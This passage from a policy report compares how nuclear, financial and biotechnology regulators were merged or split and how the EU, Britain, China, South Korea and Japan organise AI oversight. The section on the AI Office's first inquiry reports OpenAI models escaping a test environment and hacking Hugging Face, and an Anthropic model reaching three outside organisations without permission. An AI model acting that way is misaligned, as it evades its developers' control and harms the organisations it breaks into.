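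Japan waited much longer to separate the two roles. Its nuclear safety agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami cut power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. An inquiry commissioned by parliament called the accident man-made. It concluded that regulators and the plant's owner had known for years that a large tsunami could cause a total loss of power, and that regulators had let the industry put off improvements.

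In September 2012 Japan opened the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry. The reform was a merger as well as a split, because the authority took over the work of a separate safety commission and, later, a technical institute. The law restricted officials' return to ministries that promote nuclear power, to discourage them from pleasing a future employer.

The new authority has been much stricter. In 2021 it barred the owner of the Fukushima plant from running another plant because of security failures. In 2024 it refused permission to restart a reactor that might stand above an active fault, its first refusal under the standards it introduced after the accident. Japan had 54 reactors before the disaster, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024. Opposition from courts and local governments caused some of the delay. Meanwhile, power companies burned more imported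 gas and coal, which raised electricity bills and caused pollution.

It is harder to tell how much safer the reactors are. Suppose the chance of a serious accident somewhere in Japan was 1 per cent a year under the old system. The chance of going 12 years without one would then be 89 per cent (0.99¹²), or 94 per cent if the reform halved the risk. Twelve years without a serious accident are therefore almost as likely under a bad regulator as under a good one. A regulator of frontier models would face the same difficulty with catastrophes, so Congress would have to judge it by other measures, such as how many dangerous faults it finds before release.

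The nuclear cases are relevant to CAISI, which both tests models for dangers and helps American industry. Combining these roles matters less while CAISI only gives advice, but if Congress let it block releases, it would resemble the Atomic Energy Commission. Gates's central body would have a related problem, since he wants the government both to spread the use of AI and to restrain its developers. A coordinating body can reasonably weigh those aims against each other, but it would be safer to keep it out of safety decisions about particular models.

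### A single financial regulator that failed

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) is the closest of these examples to a single regulator. The government announced it in 1997 to combine the functions of several supervisory bodies, some of them run by the industry itself (Gibson Dunn, 2010). The FSA supervised banks, insurers, stockbrokers and financial advisers, overseeing both their solvency and their treatment of customers.

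In September 2007 customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that relied heavily on short-term borrowing. The next month the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, admitted that the regulator had not fully understood how tighter credit would affect the bank (Central Banking, *UK enters new regulatory landscape*). An internal review later found that the FSA had planned to leave three years between full assessments of Northern Rock. In 2008 the government had to take over or rescue several much larger lenders.

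In *A new approach to financial regulation* (2010), the new UK government's Treasury blamed the FSA's structure. It called the regulator "monolithic" and complained that the FSA had to deal with everything from the largest investment banks to the smallest financial advisers. The Treasury argued that keeping banks solvent and protecting customers require different approaches and cultures, and that customers had lost out when one organisation did both. It also criticised the FSA for checking whether firms complied with rules instead of examining whether their business made sense.

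But the same document describes another failure that had little to do with the FSA's size. The Bank of England was responsible for financial stability but lacked the tools to protect it. The FSA had tools but concentrated on individual firms. The Treasury looked after the law and had no clear duty to manage a crisis. Nobody had both the duty and the power to deal with risks that built up across many firms, a problem the FSA's chairman called "underlap". A second UK Government paper titled *A new approach to financial regulation*, from 2012, conceded that nobody had a satisfactory answer to the question "who is in charge?"

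In April 2013 Britain replaced the Financial Services Authority with two regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority, then a subsidiary of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, while the Financial Conduct Authority oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. A new committee at the Bank of England watches for risks to the whole financial system and can direct both regulators on some matters. Woodward (2013) predicted in *New institutions but old ideas* that there would be more crises and scandals because the new bodies had kept the old philosophy of regulation.

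The results since then are mixed. Britain has avoided another banking collapse like that of 2008, but the new structure isn't the only reason, because banks everywhere now have to hold more capital. London Capital & Finance went bankrupt in 2019 after selling £237 million of high-risk bonds to about 11,600 people. The Financial Conduct Authority had authorised the firm but, despite specialising in customer protection, paid too little attention to the bonds because selling them was mostly outside its formal remit. An independent investigation found in 2020 that the regulator had failed to look at the business as a whole.

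Other countries' experience in the 2008 financial crisis doesn't show which structure works better either. Iceland had a single financial regulator and its banks collapsed, while the United States, where the crisis began, divided supervision among many agencies. Australia, which already had separate regulators for soundness and conduct, came through well, but it also benefited from Chinese demand for its minerals.

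The "underlap" is the useful part of the British case for AI. A weakness in one general-purpose model can affect hospitals and banks at once, much as bad mortgage debts affected many lenders. A new AI regulator would not deal with this if its staff examined one product at a time. The committee at the Bank of England is a better example to follow, because its job is to look across firms and it can make the regulators act on some of what it finds. But banks have had to report their loans and losses in standard forms for decades, and AI developers have no comparable accounts for a similar committee to read.

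### Biotechnology under three agencies and under one

Biotechnology is a closer comparison to AI, because people use the same methods to make medicines, crops and insects. In 1986 the US government decided that existing laws were mostly sufficient and, in its Coordinated Framework, divided oversight of biotechnology products among three agencies. The FDA was responsible for food and medicines, the Environmental Protection Agency for pesticides and some microbes, and the Agriculture Department for risks to plants and livestock.

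The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up in 2021, recommended a central coordination office in April 2025. In the July 2026 version of its report, NSCEB (2026) counts more than 15 federal offices and programmes with some part in regulation. None has the authority to settle disputes over jurisdiction. Developers of mosquitoes engineered to spread less disease or have fewer offspring went from agency to agency for nearly ten years, because an insect might count as an animal drug, a pesticide or a threat to plants and animals. The Environmental Protection Agency, acting alone, took five years to approve similar mosquitoes altered without genetic engineering.

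This is only one pair of products, and regulators may have had good reasons to spend longer on the engineered insects. Staffing also explains some delays, and a single agency with the same staff would still have a queue. The Agriculture Department received an average of 4.5 requests for review a year from 1992 to 2022, then 43 in 2023. Experts told the commission that the FDA had nine people working on the safety of foods from engineered plants and microbes.

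The three agencies can also work quickly together. In the 1990s a virus was destroying Hawaii's papaya farms, and scientists led by Dennis Gonsalves developed a resistant variety. All three agencies reviewed it, and farmers could grow it by 1997, five years after scientists found the virus on commercial farms.

Old statutes have left gaps as well as overlaps. The Agriculture Department's authority over engineered plants came from laws against plant pests. In 2011 it concluded that it could not regulate a lawn grass engineered to survive weedkiller, because the company had used no genetic material from plant pests and had inserted the genes with a device that shoots them into cells. The department broadened its rules in 2020, while exempting some familiar kinds of plant, but a federal court struck down the new rules in 2024. An AI developer that avoids medical device rules by calling its product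 a general assistant is using a similar gap.

By contrast, Australia's Gene Technology Act, in force since 2001, created a single Gene Technology Regulator, whose licence is required for most work with genetically modified organisms, whatever their intended use. The lawn grass would have needed a licence there. The law has also set deadlines for decisions, traditionally 255 working days for a commercial release, excluding time spent waiting for information from the applicant. A review completed in 2018 found the system was working well and recommended matching the rules more closely to risk.

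Other national bodies still approve foods, medicines and farm chemicals made with the same techniques, so the Australian regulator is closer to a lead authority than a single regulator. State governments can also overrule it in practice. The regulator licensed genetically modified canola in 2003, but the main canola-growing states banned the crop because they feared losing export customers. Farmers in New South Wales and Victoria could not grow it commercially until 2008. Because the role of the states had not been settled, having one national regulator saved canola growers little time.

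Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority has licensed fertility clinics and research on human embryos since 1991, under a law that followed years of public debate about in vitro fertilisation. The law bans keeping embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days, so officials do not have to decide that moral question case by case.

The authority's handling of mitochondrial donation shows the advantages. This technique uses part of a donor's egg to prevent a mother from passing on certain severe diseases. Parliament voted to allow it in 2015, and the authority approved its cautious use in 2016 and licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017. In 2025, doctors reported the births of eight children. Since late 2015, the US Congress has stopped the FDA from considering applications for such treatments. This difference is due more to the two legislatures than to the number of regulators. However,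 American fertility clinics operate without any federal equivalent of the British licence.

In 2010 the British government proposed to abolish the authority and divide its work among larger health bodies to save money. It dropped the plan in 2013 after most respondents to a consultation objected. An independent review that year recommended keeping the authority but running it more efficiently. The authority has since complained about gaps in its powers, and in 2023 it asked to be able to fine clinics and to have more control over the unproven extra treatments that some of them sell.

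This record is encouraging for a regulator of frontier models, which would also oversee a few organisations doing technically difficult work. It is much less relevant to an agency for all AI, because anyone with a computer can adapt a small AI model, while embryologists need a laboratory and a licence from the authority. Parliament also agreed the main limits before the authority opened, and no legislature has reached a similar agreement about what AI developers may build.

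The American commission proposed a National Biotechnology Coordination Office instead of copying Australia. The office would sit in the president's executive office and leave regulatory powers with the three agencies. Gates wants something similar for AI, but the commission's plan is more detailed. The office's director would also hold a post in OMB and oversee biotechnology budgets across the government. If the regulators could not agree on how to handle a product, another part of OMB could decide for them and enforce its decision. Congress would amend the old statutes to specify which agency covers which product.

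The proposed biotechnology office would have the power to settle disputes, which the cyber director lacks, so it could help show whether that power makes a difference. Congress has not yet created it. The defence act for 2026 gave the Pentagon its own biotechnology management office, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnology in the FY 2026 NDAA*. Supporters of the wider office offered it as an amendment to the 2027 defence bill, according to NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process*.

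### Conditions for success and the choice of cases

Regulators in these examples did better when they had legal power over what they were supposed to control. The British embryo authority could refuse a clinic a licence. Before 2013, the Bank of England had a duty to protect the financial system but few means of doing so. The US Agriculture Department had no legal power to regulate the lawn grass, and merging agencies would not have helped it unless Congress had also changed the law.

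The more successful bodies also tended to have a fairly narrow purpose. Examples are the CFPB, which combined the mortgage forms, and Japan's nuclear authority, which refused a restart. DHS and the FSA, by contrast, each had too many duties for their leaders to follow closely. But narrow jobs may just be easier. Inspecting a hundred or so fertility clinics is less demanding than preventing terrorism, patrolling the coast and responding to hurricanes, however well a government designs the department.

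These few cases cannot show whether mergers generally work better than splits. They are famous mostly because something went badly wrong. Few people write about two agencies that merged uneventfully, or about a divided system that prevented an accident. Reformers also tend to act just after an agency's worst year. Because disasters are rare, the next few years will often look better even if the reorganisation achieved nothing.

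The cases are more useful for showing how a design can fail. A government that creates an AI regulator should expect the merger to take years and should find out early which agencies would lose staff. It could also collect better evidence than earlier reformers did. Before moving any powers, it could measure how long a warning about a faulty model takes to get from a hospital regulator to a bank supervisor, and how long the developer then takes to fix the model. It could repeat both measurements every year afterwards, including in a few sectors deliberately left unchanged.

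## How other countries organise AI oversight

The European Union, Britain, China, South Korea and Japan all combine central bodies with sector regulators, and none has a single regulator for AI. Most of the AI-specific parts of these systems are less than four years old, so there is more evidence about how they are designed than about how well they work.

| System | Who makes AI rules | Who enforces them | Who coordinates | Closest arrangement |
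|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | EU legislators, with details from the Commission | The AI Office for models and some products, national authorities for the rest | A board of member states | Lead authority |
| Britain | Existing regulators, under general laws | The same regulators | A taskforce for government policy, a voluntary forum for four regulators | Sector regulators with a coordinating body |
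| China | The internet regulator, usually jointly with ministries | The same bodies, each in its own field | The internet regulator | Lead authority |
| South Korea | Parliament and the science ministry | The science ministry, beside sector regulators | A committee chaired by the president | Lead authority |
| Japan | Ministries, mostly under older laws | The same ministries | A headquarters chaired by the prime minister | Coordinating body |

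### The European Union's division of labour

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as exploiting people's vulnerabilities. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and requires chatbots to tell people they are talking to a machine. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the content used in training. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

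The EU's AI Office enforces the rules on models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). No US agency has comparable powers over frontier models.

National authorities enforce most of the other rules. Product-safety bodies and financial supervisors cover AI in their own fields. A board with one representative from each member state coordinates the authorities. It can advise them but cannot order them to open a case. At its tenth meeting, in November, members compared their experience of policing the market and the banned practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

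### What the Digital Omnibus changed

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, eight months after the Commission proposed it (Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives the full timeline). It is best known for delaying most duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. It also changed how responsibilities are divided between the AI Office and national authorities.

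The original Act already let the AI Office supervise products whose makers also developed the underlying model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, makes the office the only supervisor of such products, even if the model and the product come from different companies in the same group. It also makes the office responsible for supervising AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

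Suppose Google sells a hiring tool that runs on its own Gemini model. The AI Office supervises Google, while a German authority supervises a Munich employer that uses the tool. If a Munich start-up builds a rival tool on Gemini, the German authority supervises the start-up too, even if both tools make the same mistake. The AI Office still supervises the Gemini model.

Under the law, national authorities rather than the AI Office remain responsible for AI in products covered by EU safety law, in critical infrastructure such as water and power supply, and in the courts. They also oversee certain systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide. A bank that trained its own model and used it to score loans would therefore still answer to its financial supervisor.

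The EU moved towards sector rules for machinery. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), AI in machines now has to satisfy only the machinery safety law, which must protect people equally well. This changes the rules more than who enforces them, because product-safety authorities were already responsible.

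The AI Office also gained powers to inspect the products it supervises. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* compared these powers to those in competition law, and reported that member states had also added detailed procedures for using them. For example, a company may decline to answer a "simple request" for information about a product, but it can be fined if it answers falsely. If the office makes the request by formal decision, the company can also be fined for an incomplete answer. Officials cannot enter offices outside the EU, such as those in San Francisco, but the AI Office can order a company to provide access to its system and explain it.

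Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mainly gave itself more time. This criticism is fair if, as Raposo argues, the Act's main fault is that it demands too much of companies. It is less fair to the new division of authority, which gives several of the world's most widely used AI products a single supervisor for the whole EU.

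The European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, so it comes under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Separate teams in the Commission enforce the two laws. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface sees this as the main remaining gap and wants the teams to connect their risk assessments, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The preamble to the Omnibus makes that harder, because it says enforcers may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The law can therefore stop colleagues in one organisation from sharing what they know, which supporters of a single regulator often assume they will do.

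### The AI Office's first inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

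The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The vendor of the hospital's triage assistant could use the last channel if the model's developer refused to supply technical documents.

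In October Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, disclosed that the EU AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. An Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations without permission. The office wrote to both companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. A month later it requested more information: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

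*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape during testing, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The Act generally exempts tests that a developer runs before releasing a model, but it also requires developers of the most advanced models to guard against losing control of them. If the exemption applies, the gap is in the statute, and a single regulator enforcing the same law would have the same difficulty.

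Staffing is also a problem. The unit responsible for these cases had 36 people when its powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026) and about 40 by the autumn. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030 (AI Founders, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, 2026). The Omnibus promises the office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

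Campaigners want the office to move from asking questions to carrying out evaluations and, if necessary, fining developers and removing models from the market. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several groups pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers themselves declare, such as how much computing power they used. Four months is too short to judge a new enforcer, especially when its jurisdiction is disputed. But however large the fines, the office will have to rely on developers' honesty if it cannot check their figures.

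### Spain, Ireland and Germany under one law

The AI Act lets each member state choose its own authorities, so 27 countries will apply the same rules through different institutions. Comparing their results is probably the closest anyone will get to an experiment on regulatory structure.

Spain set up a dedicated body, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, which began work in A Coruña in June 2024. It belongs to the ministry for digital transformation, which also promotes AI. The agency has helped run a trial in which the makers of 12 high-risk systems practised complying with the EU's AI Act, and has turned some of the lessons into guides for companies. It would share supervision with other bodies under a draft bill that the government approved in March 2025, which left much of biometric identification to the data protection agency, AI in the courts to the judiciary's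 governing council, and finance to the financial supervisors.

Ireland chose to divide AI oversight among several authorities. By September 2025 it had named 15, including the central bank, the medicines regulator, the media regulator and the Workplace Relations Commission, which handles employment disputes. The government also planned a central AI Office of Ireland to coordinate them and give them access to a shared group of technical experts. It published an outline of the necessary law in February 2026 and aimed to open the office that August. Ireland's choices matter to the rest of the EU because many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin.

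A bill that Germany's cabinet approved in February 2026 would make the Federal Network Agency the main AI authority. The agency regulates electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways, and already had engineers, lawyers and experience of enforcing EU digital laws. It would also run a centre of expertise for the other authorities, while the financial supervisor would cover AI in finance. Germany's data protection authorities objected, because they thought the AI Act had given them the job of supervising AI in policing and some other sensitive fields.

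The three designs differ less than they appear to, because the Act steers all of them towards leaving medical devices and banking with existing supervisors. They differ most on uses that no established regulator clearly covers. For example, a complaint about biased hiring software would go to AI specialists in Spain, probably to employment specialists in Ireland, and to a network regulator in Germany.

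Nobody can make that comparison yet, because the duties for hiring software do not apply until December 2027. Until then, the national authorities mainly have the bans on certain practices and the transparency rules to enforce. Even then, the comparison will be difficult, because Germany will have many more cases than Ireland, and a well-funded agency may perform better than a poorly funded one under any design.

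Many governments also missed the Act's August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities and a single point of contact. By March 2026 only eight countries had notified the Commission of a contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高. According to the Omnibus, slow national preparations and late technical standards made compliance more burdensome than expected. Denmark was among the first to name authorities for the banned practices, in 2025. But it had no national supervisor for the transparency rules when they began to apply in August 2026, so Danes had nowhere in Denmark to complain (B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026)).

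These delays affect the AI Office too. When a national authority suspects a product the office supervises, it refers the case through its country's single point of contact, and the office replies the same way. A country without a contact point has no settled way to refer a case.

### Britain's regulators and the Prime Minister's taskforce

Britain has no general AI statute. Since 2023 the government has asked existing regulators to use the laws they already enforce to apply five principles, which cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge decisions. The medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices, the Financial Conduct Authority with AI in financial services, and the Information Commissioner's Office with personal data.

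Four UK regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum: the Information Commissioner, the competition authority, Ofcom (which regulates broadcasting, telecommunications and online safety) and the Financial Conduct Authority. The first three founded the forum in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined a year later. The forum has no power over its members. In 2024 it began a one-year trial that let companies put questions to all four regulators at once about products that concerned several of them. The medicines regulator is not a member, so the forum could help more easily with the triage assistant's leak of patient files than with its ranking of older patients.

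Applying existing laws to foreign developers can be slow. In 2022 the UK Information Commissioner fined Clearview AI, an American company that had collected people's photographs from the internet for facial recognition, more than £7.5 million. A tribunal overturned the decision the next year because the company's customers were foreign law enforcement agencies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that the Commissioner did have jurisdiction. Settling that question took more than three years, even though the regulator's legal powers in this field were relatively strong.

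Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, mostly under voluntary agreements with developers. It is much better funded than CAISI, its American counterpart, but neither can order a developer to fix a model or delay a release. The EU's AI Office has such powers, but its safety unit has only about 40 people. An ideal regulator would combine the British institute's experts with the European office's powers, but no government has yet created one.

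In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, reorganised the departments behind this system. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that AI strategy, the adoption of AI in public services and the AI Security Institute would move to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The government broke up the science and technology department, which had been responsible for all three, and moved online safety to the culture department and science and innovation to the business department.

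A new AI Taskforce directs the strategy. The government modelled it partly on the taskforce that bought Britain's Covid vaccines, which it described as an empowered unit "with clear accountability to the Prime Minister". The AI Taskforce's lines of accountability are harder to follow. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads the taskforce and attends Cabinet. The taskforce reports to Narayan and to the country's most senior civil servant, while its chair, Patrick Vallance, reports directly to Burnham. In August the government also appointed a senior official, Ollie Ilott, to lead the taskforce (Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026)).

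The vaccine taskforce's aim was also easier to measure, because it had to obtain vaccines that worked. The AI Taskforce has to improve public services and raise economic growth, and it shares an office with the institute that looks for dangers in the same technology. As with CAISI, this combination would matter more if the institute gained power over releases.

Reactions to the reorganisation were mixed. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, wrote that Burnham had scattered technology policy across government. Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026) warned that putting AI policy in one department and digital and data policy in others would make good decisions harder. Members of the House of Lords asked what would happen to funding and strategy for AI and science (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions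 Andy Burnham's AI plans*). A dispute about chatbots and children now involves the Cabinet Office (AI), the culture department (online safety) and Ofcom (enforcement). Centralising AI policy separated it from related policy areas, much as critics of a national AI regulator predict.

Gates published his August essay five weeks after these changes. Howse (2026), in *Gates's call for AI coordination tests UK's sector-led model*, read it as a challenge to Britain's reliance on separate regulators, which Gates had warned could overlook risks that span several sectors. Howse also pointed out that Britain had just moved AI strategy up to the Cabinet Office without changing who regulates companies. Britain had already adopted part of what Gates recommends. The taskforce can set priorities for departments, but its published remit does not let it instruct Ofcom or the Information Commissioner. None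 of the three can make a developer fix a frontier model simply because the model is dangerous.

### China's internet regulator and its partners

The Cyberspace Administration of China supervises online content and data, and is also an office of the Communist Party. It has led AI regulation since 2022, when rules on recommendation algorithms took effect. It usually issues AI rules jointly with other bodies, and each enforces them in its own field. For example, the police deal with crimes and the industry ministry deals with telecommunications companies. Medical AI still needs approval from the medicines regulator.

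China's 2023 rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) became less strict once more agencies were involved. In April, the Cyberspace Administration published a draft on its own that would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. Seven bodies, including the science ministry and the economic planning agency, issued the final version in July. It required companies only to take effective measures to improve the data, and it expressly exempted tools that they do not offer to the public. The bodies responsible for economic growth probably helped soften the rules, though companies and academics had also criticised the draft.

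A company that offers the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must assess its safety and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. Under an official technical standard from 2024, the model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed registration. In April 2025 the administration began a campaign against AI misuse, and it reported action against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

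China has a lead authority that can keep a chatbot off the market, but one of that authority's main purposes is political control of information. Many of the test questions that a model must refuse concern the state and the Party, so passing is weak evidence that the model can rank emergency patients fairly. A hospital's internal triage assistant might not need to register at all. Companies must also register algorithms and generative AI separately. The government has put off a comprehensive AI law that it once listed in its legislative plans.

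Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the system works. The administration publishes how many services it has registered and removed, but few details of those it rejected. Chinese journalists and lawyers also cannot criticise it as freely as Voss criticised the AI Office.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT writes the detailed rules, advises companies on whether their products count as "high-impact", and can investigate violations and order companies to correct them. High-impact uses include medical devices, hiring and lending. A committee chaired by the president sets the national strategy, while the privacy commission and other sector regulators keep their own powers. This makes the ministry a lead authority, although it is also responsible for building up the Korean AI industry.

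The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, apart from exceptional cases. It has spent much of that time publishing guidelines and answering companies' questions. The first year has therefore tested companies' understanding of the law more than the ministry's ability to enforce it.

In a survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, published shortly before the law took effect, only 2 per cent had a plan for complying. Rights groups complained that most duties fall on companies that supply AI. A hospital or employer that only uses AI may count as a customer in need of protection, while its patients or job applicants have few rights under the Act. The Act's safety duties for very large models apply above 10^26 computing operations, and officials acknowledged in January that no existing model was known to reach that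 figure.

South Korea's older privacy law has had quicker effects. In February 2025 the country's privacy commission got the Chinese company DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its chatbot there over how the company handled personal data. The app returned about two months later. The commission did not need an AI statute for this, but it could act only on privacy.

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The law created an AI Strategic Headquarters, which opened that September. The prime minister chairs it, and every cabinet minister is a member. In December the cabinet adopted the national AI plan that the headquarters had drafted. Ministries still regulate AI in medicine, finance and transport under older laws. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and advise the companies involved, but the Act contains no penalties.

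The Japanese headquarters is the closest of these bodies to the central one Gates wants for the United States. Its chair can settle a dispute between two ministers, a power the American cyber director lacks, and it produced its first plan in less than four months. It seems to have less influence over companies. In October 2025, after OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 produced clips resembling well-known Japanese cartoon characters, the government asked the company not to infringe copyright. OpenAI promised rights holders more control, but it was also facing complaints from American film studios, so the Japanese request may have made little difference.

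### AI or national habits

Each of these designs resembles how the same government regulated other fields before AI. The European Commission already supervised the largest online platforms, while national authorities supervised smaller ones. China put the body that controlled websites in charge of chatbots. Japan already had cabinet headquarters for space, ocean policy and cybersecurity, and its ministries have long used informal advice where other governments would issue orders. Germany has repeatedly given its network agency new industries to regulate, beginning with telecommunications in the 1990s.

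Differences in AI oversight are easier to explain by constitutions than by the nature of the technology, since Britain, Japan, South Korea and the EU use many of the same American models. The EU can act only where its treaties allow, and its member states guard their control of police and courts, which is why the AI Office's new powers do not cover those areas. A British prime minister can abolish a department quickly, as Burnham did within days of taking office, but an American president would generally need approval from Congress.

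One common feature does seem to come from the technology. All five governments have created some central means of examining general-purpose models, a task sector regulators were not equipped for. The EU has its AI Office, China has registration tests, and Britain, Japan and South Korea have safety institutes. But governments also copy one another. Japan and South Korea announced their institutes after Britain promoted the idea at an international summit in November 2023, so the five governments' agreement is weaker evidence than five independent decisions would be.

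American reformers should be cautious about copying another country's whole system. A company in Tokyo may give great weight to a request from the prime minister's office, but an American company might sue over a similar request. Individual parts are easier to borrow. For example, Congress could give an agency the EU AI Office's power to demand access to models without adopting the EU's rules for hiring software.

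### What the outcome data can show

In January 2026 authorities under several of these systems had to deal with the same product. Users of the social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. Ofcom opened an investigation under Britain's online safety law on 12 January. Within days South Korea's media regulator asked X for a plan to protect minors, and Japan's Cabinet Office asked it to improve its safeguards. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January. It used the EU's law on online platforms because the AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers.

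X restricted the feature in mid-January, before the Commission opened its case. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and California's attorney general was also investigating, so nobody can say which government persuaded the company. The order in which the investigations began may also reflect local publicity and each regulator's procedures. The timing therefore does not show that the European system is worse than the British or Japanese one.

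The Grok case illustrates gaps in oversight. Ofcom could investigate X as a social network, but said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in Grok's separate app because of the way the law treated chatbots. The Information Commissioner opened its own investigation into the use of personal data, which did cover xAI, the company behind Grok. Having two regulators with different powers helped here. The EU later used the Digital Omnibus to ban AI systems that generate such images without reasonable safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal, which is fast for EU legislation but was a long wait for the people depicted.

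Most other figures measure activity, such as registrations in China, requests for information in Brussels, and the number of countries that have named a contact. They don't show how much harm a regulator prevented, and some can mislead. If Ireland received 50 complaints about AI in a year and Spain received 200, Ireland would have more than twice as many per person. That could mean that Irish products were worse, that Ireland's 15 authorities were easier to find, or that people in other countries complained about companies with headquarters in Dublin.

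Accident counts have a similar weakness, because a new duty to report incidents raises the total even if AI becomes safer. A fair comparison would need the same definition of an incident in every country and figures from before the reforms, which hardly any government collected.

Under the Omnibus, the AI Office must answer every case that a national authority refers to it and give reasons if it declines. Those replies could eventually provide more useful figures, by showing how often neither authority takes up a case and whether Spain, Ireland or Germany is better at spotting cases the office should handle. The law doesn't require the office to send its replies to anyone but the national contact, so outsiders will see them only if somebody decides to publish them.
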